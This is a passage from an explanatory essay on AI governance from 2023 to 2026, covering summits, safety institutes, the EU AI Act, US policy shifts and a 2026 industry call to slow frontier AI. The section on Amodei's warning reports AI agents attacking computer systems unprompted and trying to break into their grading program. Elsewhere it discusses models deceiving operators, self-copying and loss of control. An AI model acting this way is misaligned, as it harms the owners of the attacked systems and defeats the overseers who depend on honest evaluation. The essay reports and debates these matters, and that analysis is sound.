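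The declaration calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" but mostly leaves them to existing international efforts. The countries' own agenda focused on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They agreed to study its risks together and to develop policies such as safety testing. They were especially worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

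The UK government described bias and privacy as risks "beyond frontier AI" in its summary of the summit. That was a poor way to divide the subject, because frontier models can be biased too, as later tests of GPT-4 showed.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners protested in an open letter to Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes their complaint that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted the summit to address workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants judged by their postcode, predictive policing, and artists and small businesses losing out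 to a few large firms.

The declaration largely supports their complaint about the agenda, although cyberattacks and disinformation were hardly speculative. They also objected to the guest list. The government had invited some civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, but the organisers called this involvement "selective and limited". Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress said that working people had been left out.

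The signatories argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for outside testing and the right to appeal, which could help against many kinds of harm. It is less plausible for biological weapons, since a government would learn little about stopping someone from making a virus by regulating hiring software.

### Institutes with a wide remit

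The remit of Britain's new AI Safety Institute was broader than the summit's agenda. The UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out four areas for the institute's first tests. One is whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. Another is models' effects on society, including biased outputs, privacy harms, manipulation and "systemic discrimination". The other two are how easily attackers could get around a model's safeguards, and whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself without permission. In early 2024 the institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

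Its powers were much narrower than its interests. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and took no responsibility for decisions to release one. The government justified creating it partly by arguing that national security tests need secret information that only a state can have.

During the summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, the agency that had tested face recognition algorithms for differences between groups. In a speech in London that week, Vice-President Kamala Harris described a man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Meredith Whittaker had used the word in the same way that spring. Harris said that AI safety had to cover such harms as well as threats to all of humanity.

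### Both concerns in one European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, regulates the two kinds of harm separately. The European Commission's 2021 proposal mainly covered how people use AI, banning a few practices and setting strict duties for others. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
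|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Among others, scoring people by their social behaviour, predicting crime from profiling alone, and scraping faces to build databases | In force since February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | In force since August 2025, but developers of older models have until August 2027 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | Same dates, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
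| Transparency | Telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | In force since August 2026, with extra time until December for older systems to mark their output |
| High-risk uses | Among others, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and border control | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

The rules on high-risk uses do most to address the harms that AI ethics researchers documented. Developers will have to examine their data for bias, keep records and design their systems so that a person can oversee them. Public bodies will have to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it. High-risk systems include those that decide whether to grant, cut or reclaim public benefits, so the rules would probably have covered the Dutch tax authority's risk model.

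These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to it in May 2026. They cited late technical standards and the burden on business, not a need to deal with extinction risk first. The same agreement added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

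The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" more broadly than catastrophe, as large-scale harm from the most capable models, including harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft had also listed large-scale discrimination. The final code requires developers to consider fundamental rights only when they look for further risks, which gives them more freedom to decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

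In December 2026, a company must test whether its most capable new model could help someone make or use weapons, but an authority using software to reclaim benefits does not yet have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. Other laws, including Europe's data protection rules, still protect the people affected, though similar protections did not prevent the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### Britain drops bias

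In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would focus on the most serious risks and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said its work "won't change". The two statements are hard to reconcile on bias, because the institute's first priorities had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

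The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, as saying he was "deeply concerned". The fact-checking charity Full Fact calls the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raises another concern, that the institute was moving closer to the military just as AI companies were offering it models with known security weaknesses.

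After the change, the institute still covered both present and future harms. It gained a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects included AI-made images of child sexual abuse, a crime that already has victims. It also remained concerned with loss of control. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records a minister telling Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Manipulation, which had been on the 2023 list of societal impacts, also remained a subject, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still featured a large study of how chatbots persuade people. Discrimination was dropped because it fitted neither crime nor national security, whereas the older dispute had been about whether a harm was happening yet.

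### Washington drops "safety" and "fairness"

Four months later, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre stayed within the same agency, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government.

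Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

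The centre's instructions support both readings. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's plan for it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute had already been working on such risks. But "demonstrable" leaves little room for loss of control, which nobody can demonstrate to sceptics in advance. As written, then, the plan was a setback both for people who feared extinction and for those who studied discrimination.

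Changes to federal guidance affected work on discrimination more directly. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the AI Safety Institute's outside partners, and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. In April the Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2024 rules for federal agencies. Agencies must still test AI used for important decisions and give people a way to appeal, but the new rules dropped the specific requirement to look for and reduce discrimination.

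President Trump also told agencies that month to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is harm to one group from a practice that appears to treat everyone alike. Most algorithmic bias researchers have documented is of this kind. Nobody meant the hospital algorithm to favour white patients, so a law against only deliberate discrimination would not have applied to it.

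In July the White House recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guide to managing AI risks. A separate order required agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" language models. Officials in Washington were still concerned about "bias", but they increasingly used the word to mean a chatbot's political slant rather than the unequal treatment of defendants or patients.

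### The British institute in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the British institute was giving more prominent warnings about loss of control. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the institute, which said that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The institute added that it remained highly uncertain, and it also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on principles including control, transparency and independent verification.

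The institute still depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it "has no legal power to compel companies to share models". In September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and restoring access took 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help build a British industry of firms that test AI, but note that this would require a political decision to widen its mandate.

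Other parts of the government deal with harms the institute does not cover. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created factory inspectors because its laws against child labour had achieved little without enforcement. Narayan said that the government's responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms" and cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The speech placed current harms before frontier AI, but its examples concerned women and children online rather than automated decisions by welfare offices or police forces, where the state would have to restrain itself.

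### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international summits moved away from Bletchley's agenda. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and put more emphasis on investment, work and the public interest. About 60 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

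India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. Its themes were "people, planet and progress", and only one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration of voluntary commitments. The emphasis on jobs, inclusion and access to technology was closer to what the letter-writers of 2023 had wanted, though discussing inclusion at a summit does not necessarily give the people affected any power over AI.

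Many critics thought the new agenda still accepted too much of the industry's view of AI. Before the summit, the AI Now Institute and two partners published interviews that questioned what governments and companies meant by "impact". In one, Timnit Gebru objects to building a single giant model to serve every purpose. Her example is Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which doctors have used to transcribe patients' words. It turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into a sentence about a "terror knife" and killing people. Older speech programs made mistakes, she argues, but they did not invent whole passages. In her view, a general model can never be safe because nobody has defined what it should do.

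Gebru prefers small organisations that build tools for people they know. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand collects recordings to help revive the Māori language, and refused to license them to an American company. But when Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, investors told some small African language firms to close. Gebru proposes that such firms share data and offer their services through a single system, so that customers who need several languages do not have to go to a large company. She also says that her institute could buy a computing cluster for $400,000 that would cost almost $2 million a year to rent. It would pay for itself in about two and a half months, not counting electricity and staff.

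Her case is strongest where a small organisation knows things a large company doesn't, as with Māori or the politics of Ethiopia's languages. But a narrow tool is not always safer, as the hospital algorithm showed.

### The bills before Congress

The most prominent AI proposals in Washington in December 2026 concern the most capable models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to other people, which could help victims of smaller accidents too. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the states' rules on deepfakes and chatbots would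 remain in force.

A bill from the other tradition, the AI Civil Rights Act, has been before Congress for longer. Democrats reintroduced it in December 2025. It would ban algorithms that discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing, credit or health care, require independent audits, and turn parts of the Blueprint into law. The three frontier proposals would have the state check models before release, while this bill covers how people use algorithms to make decisions. Congress has passed neither kind of legislation, though the two are compatible.

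### What "safety" should cover

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for defining AI safety to cover all harm from AI, rather than only catastrophic harm from future systems. They also reject treating AI safety as a branch of engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would seek power.

One of their reasons is that the same research often serves both purposes. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. Most technical safety research also uses existing systems. Under the narrow definition, if two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that linked its results to future catastrophe would be doing safety research.

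Their other reason is practical. If "safety" means only preventing catastrophe, projects on discrimination lose funding before anyone has compared their merits, and ministers who ask for advice on "AI safety" do not hear from people who study discrimination. Companies can also advertise their safety work while opposing rules on the harm they do now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want shared conferences, funders who do not require a link to catastrophe, and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies.

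The broad definition of AI safety could take money from work on preventing catastrophes. Its defenders reply that this work would have to compete on its merits and would keep its priority if it reduced harm more than other work, though they suspect that it would not.

But the broad definition does not specify how to measure merit. Someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic would rank almost any work on extinction above an audit of a benefits system, and would therefore set the same budget under the broad definition as under the narrow one. If only documented harm counted, work on extinction would get no money. Under the broad definition, whoever sets the budget must at least make the comparison and defend it.

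Governments also have a reason to keep some bodies specialised, because few people can test whether a model would help to make a nerve agent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the British institute's technical staff. A government could accept the broad definition and still divide the work, as long as it funds every part. Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces Britain's discrimination law in every field, not just AI, said in 2024 that its annual budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016.

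The broad definition would involve more kinds of experts, but it would not meet the 2023 letter's demand for a powerful say for the people exposed to harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead consult people according to how much they know about preventing harm. They acknowledge that the definition also leaves out questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Much of what AI ethics researchers care about, including repayment for Robodebt's victims, would therefore still need to be addressed outside AI safety.

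## The call for a slowdown in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said the industry should develop its most capable models more slowly. Three years earlier, their companies had continued training models when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause. Many people who study or campaign against AI's present harms distrusted the new warnings. Some called them an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests.

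### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they wanted the option to slow down in case the technology outpaced the people building it, but were not yet asking anyone to do so. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

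In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI posed an existential risk to humanity. Bode (2026) plays down the warning in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, noting that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Those objections do not apply to Amodei, a co-founder of the company, who published his own warning on 12 September.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), although his chief scientist had signed the July letter.

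### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei fears that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

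Amodei's second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell works. A large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked computer systems without being asked to. They also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

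The incident gave the warnings real-world evidence, which they had mostly lacked. Bostrom's paperclip story was a thought experiment, but here a company's software had pursued a goal outside a test environment by means its developers did not intend. The incident also fitted the warning about autonomous agents that Mitchell and her colleagues had given in 2025. But the claim that such an incident could lead to a hijacked internet is still a forecast, and the claim that this could then lead to extinction is much more speculative.

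Amodei proposed three measures:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
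3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that the other side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first measure, as did OpenAI. ABC News reports that evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops.

These were calls to slow down, not to stop. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". That standard is almost impossible to check, because nobody knows how fast a company would have gone without it.

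Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thought slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about technical research, but the Future of Life Institute had also wanted time to set up regulators and outside audits. Governments did not need dangerous models to do that, and by Amodei's own account they needed those institutions by 2026.

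### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

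The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The first two layers would do little against executives who ignore their own staff. An outside auditor and a board committee might do more, but only if they could stop a project.

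In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these results and adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift is a reason to want rules that do not depend on goodwill between a US president and the companies, though it does not prove that Brockman bought lenient treatment.

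### How the critics answered

Timnit Gebru first responded in WIRED on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, calling the talk of doom a distraction and a bid for regulatory capture. She repeated the charge on the news programme Democracy Now! on 1 October, after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms of AI. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her as saying that technology leaders are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when the systems are faulty and unreliable. She thinks these leaders are lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law.

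In November, Gebru explained the motive in more detail in Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She interprets the warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he did not consider climate change the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could.

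She also connected the warnings with the companies' plans to sell shares to the public and win defence contracts. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, and Gebru said companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell. Self-interest may explain both choices, but if selling shares and delaying a sale both count as evidence of it, no decision by the companies could count as evidence against it.

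Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. This is a version of the distraction argument, for which the evidence up to 2024 was weak. The recent hacking incidents could also explain the timing. Lennard also mentions that AI companies' shares had fallen during the alarm, which would be unexpected if the warnings were meant as advertising.

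Other critics accepted more of the warning. Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against face recognition and other uses of AI for surveillance and war. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Greer says that the public cannot trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She wants Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, then hold companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevent future harm. She also warns legislators against weakening open-source models or entrenching the largest companies.

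As with the 2023 warnings, the executives' motives do not show whether the danger is real. A sincere executive may still propose rules that suit the company.

### Testing the capture argument

The strongest version of the charge does not depend on motives. Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) argues that letting AI's builders decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than the machines. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that Amodei probably believes what he writes, but argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race.

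Whether that is true depends on the proposal.

| Proposal | How it would restrain the largest companies | How it could help them |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Outsiders would see how companies train their models | Companies that already admit evaluators would have little to change |
| Agreed limits on speed | Each would give up progress it could have made | The leader could keep its lead |
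| Tests before release, with a government power to block | A failed test would stop a product | Challengers would have to pay for the same tests |
| The White House accord | Very little, since it carries no legal penalty | They could cite it to argue against binding rules |
| Lawsuits under existing law | They would pay for harm they caused | They can afford long cases and large settlements |

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company that invites evaluators can withdraw the invitation. Karpf has also seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators who earn a fraction of that may hope to be hired by the company they are checking. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen,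 the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

Karpf's objection is persuasive against a voluntary scheme, but Amodei's essay also asks governments to require other companies to admit evaluators. A law could go further and have a public body choose and pay the evaluators. The objection would then be much weaker, although evaluators might still want to work for the company later.

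The effect of a speed limit on competition depends on how regulators define it. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both must work at half speed, the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead doubles in time. If both must instead stop at a fixed level of capability until evaluators approve further work, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics have good reason to ask which kind of limit he means.

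Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit production. An exemption would let the largest companies coordinate legally. If a public body set the limit itself, the companies would not need an agreement.

Amodei had proposed a stricter system in June. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) compares it to US aircraft certification. Developers would have to submit models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power to outside tests, and the government could block models that failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

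The threshold matters because tests cost a small company proportionally more. A $20 million test would take 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but 20 per cent at one earning $100 million. A high threshold exempts the smaller company, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that reduce the burden on firms that are not at the frontier. But as computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross a fixed threshold, so legislators would have to keep revising it.

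Amodei's June proposal would also let the government recall a dangerous model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight one. A strict duty to recall models could therefore rule out powerful open-weight models and leave customers dependent on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, as Greer fears. Those companies would gain an advantage even if the rule also prevented a disaster.

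OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". A company risks little by endorsing a duty that cannot take effect until someone else builds the means to enforce it.

By November Amodei was asking for binding legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. Anthropic had also begun working with evaluators. Such a law would restrain Anthropic, perhaps more than its rivals if it remained ahead. The capture argument is therefore strong against the White House accord and private agreements on speed, but weaker against independent testing with a power to block models.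 However, the four categories Amodei chose would not let the government block a model for discriminating against people.

### Who answers for a collapsed bridge

When a bridge collapses, people blame its builder, and Gebru thinks they should likewise blame the builder of an AI model that fails. This continues the argument she and her co-authors made in 2023, when they objected to language that made programs sound like independent minds. Amodei's description of the OpenAI agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" is an example of such language, since a reader may forget that a company trained the agents and connected them to the internet. But Amodei also holds companies responsible, and wants every leading developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

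Engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear, but AI developers cannot predict everything their models will do. This difference strengthens Gebru's case, because an engineer who did not know how much weight a bridge could carry should not open it to traffic.

The comparison gives less support to her claim that existing laws are enough. Bridge builders are held responsible for a collapse, but in most countries they also need qualifications, permits and inspections beforehand. Similar requirements for AI would look much like the tests Amodei proposed in June. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which objects to the industry's concentration in a few firms, also argues that rules set in advance are likely to work better than enforcement after the fact.

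Regulators and businesses could still make more use of existing law. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. A business that suffers losses because an AI agent broke into its systems could also sue the developer for negligence without proving that anyone intended the attack.

But a right to sue is of little use when the harm breaks no law or the authorities won't enforce it. Nobody showed that the hospital algorithm had broken the law, and since 2025 federal agencies have given low priority to unintended discrimination. Bode, who considers the panic over doomsday a misdirection, thinks the deadlier problem is that America's regulators no longer function. If he is right, relying on existing law would leave much of the harm without a remedy.

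The government can affect such cases by taking a side, as it has in copyright. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 American lawsuits over AI and copyrighted works, eight of which he is helping to bring. In September the US government filed a statement in one case supporting the view that training on such works is fair use, and therefore lawful without permission. Butterick dismisses much of the talk of doom as science fiction, but he agrees that AI escaping its container is plausible and already happening.

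Lawsuits are weakest against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose, with an invented probability, that a company of that size ran a 1 per cent risk of causing $14 trillion of damage:

expected damage to others = 0.01 × $14 trillion = $140 billion

expected loss to the company = 0.01 × $1.4 trillion = $14 billion

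Even a court that always ruled correctly would give the company only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. After human extinction, no court or claimant would be left. Liability therefore suits most of the harms Gebru has documented, but anyone who takes catastrophe seriously needs rules that apply before the harm occurs. Liability and such rules can be used together, as they are for bridges.

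### Autonomous weapons

Both communities have campaigned against weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of researchers signed it, as did Musk and Hassabis. They based their case on the risk of an arms race, rather than extinction, and feared that dictators and terrorists could use the cheap weapons it produced for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group.

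In 2018 Meredith Whittaker helped organise a protest by thousands of Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. The employees did not want their work to help the military choose targets, even though Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

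The two groups' reasons partly overlap. People worried about loss of control see danger in giving lethal force to systems that may not do what their operators intend. Critics such as Gebru also worry about the harm weapons do when they work as intended, which blaming builders for failures does not address. Both groups can support a rule that a person must approve each attack, but the Dutch officials reviewed risk scores without knowing the reasons behind them, which suggests that such approval may be a weak safeguard. A soldier with a few seconds to confirm a target could also have to decide without knowing why the system chose it.

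Companies have also taken up the issue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. That would protect people in the United States but not people American forces might attack abroad, and it is much narrower than the ban the 2015 signatories wanted.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied to Gebru that he had left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons but still considered extinction the greater danger. His case is evidence against the idea that people who fear extinction don't care about nearer harms, though one person cannot show what is typical. People can also act first on a danger they rank lower. An employee can refuse to work for a company because of its weapons policy before people agree on how likely extinction is.
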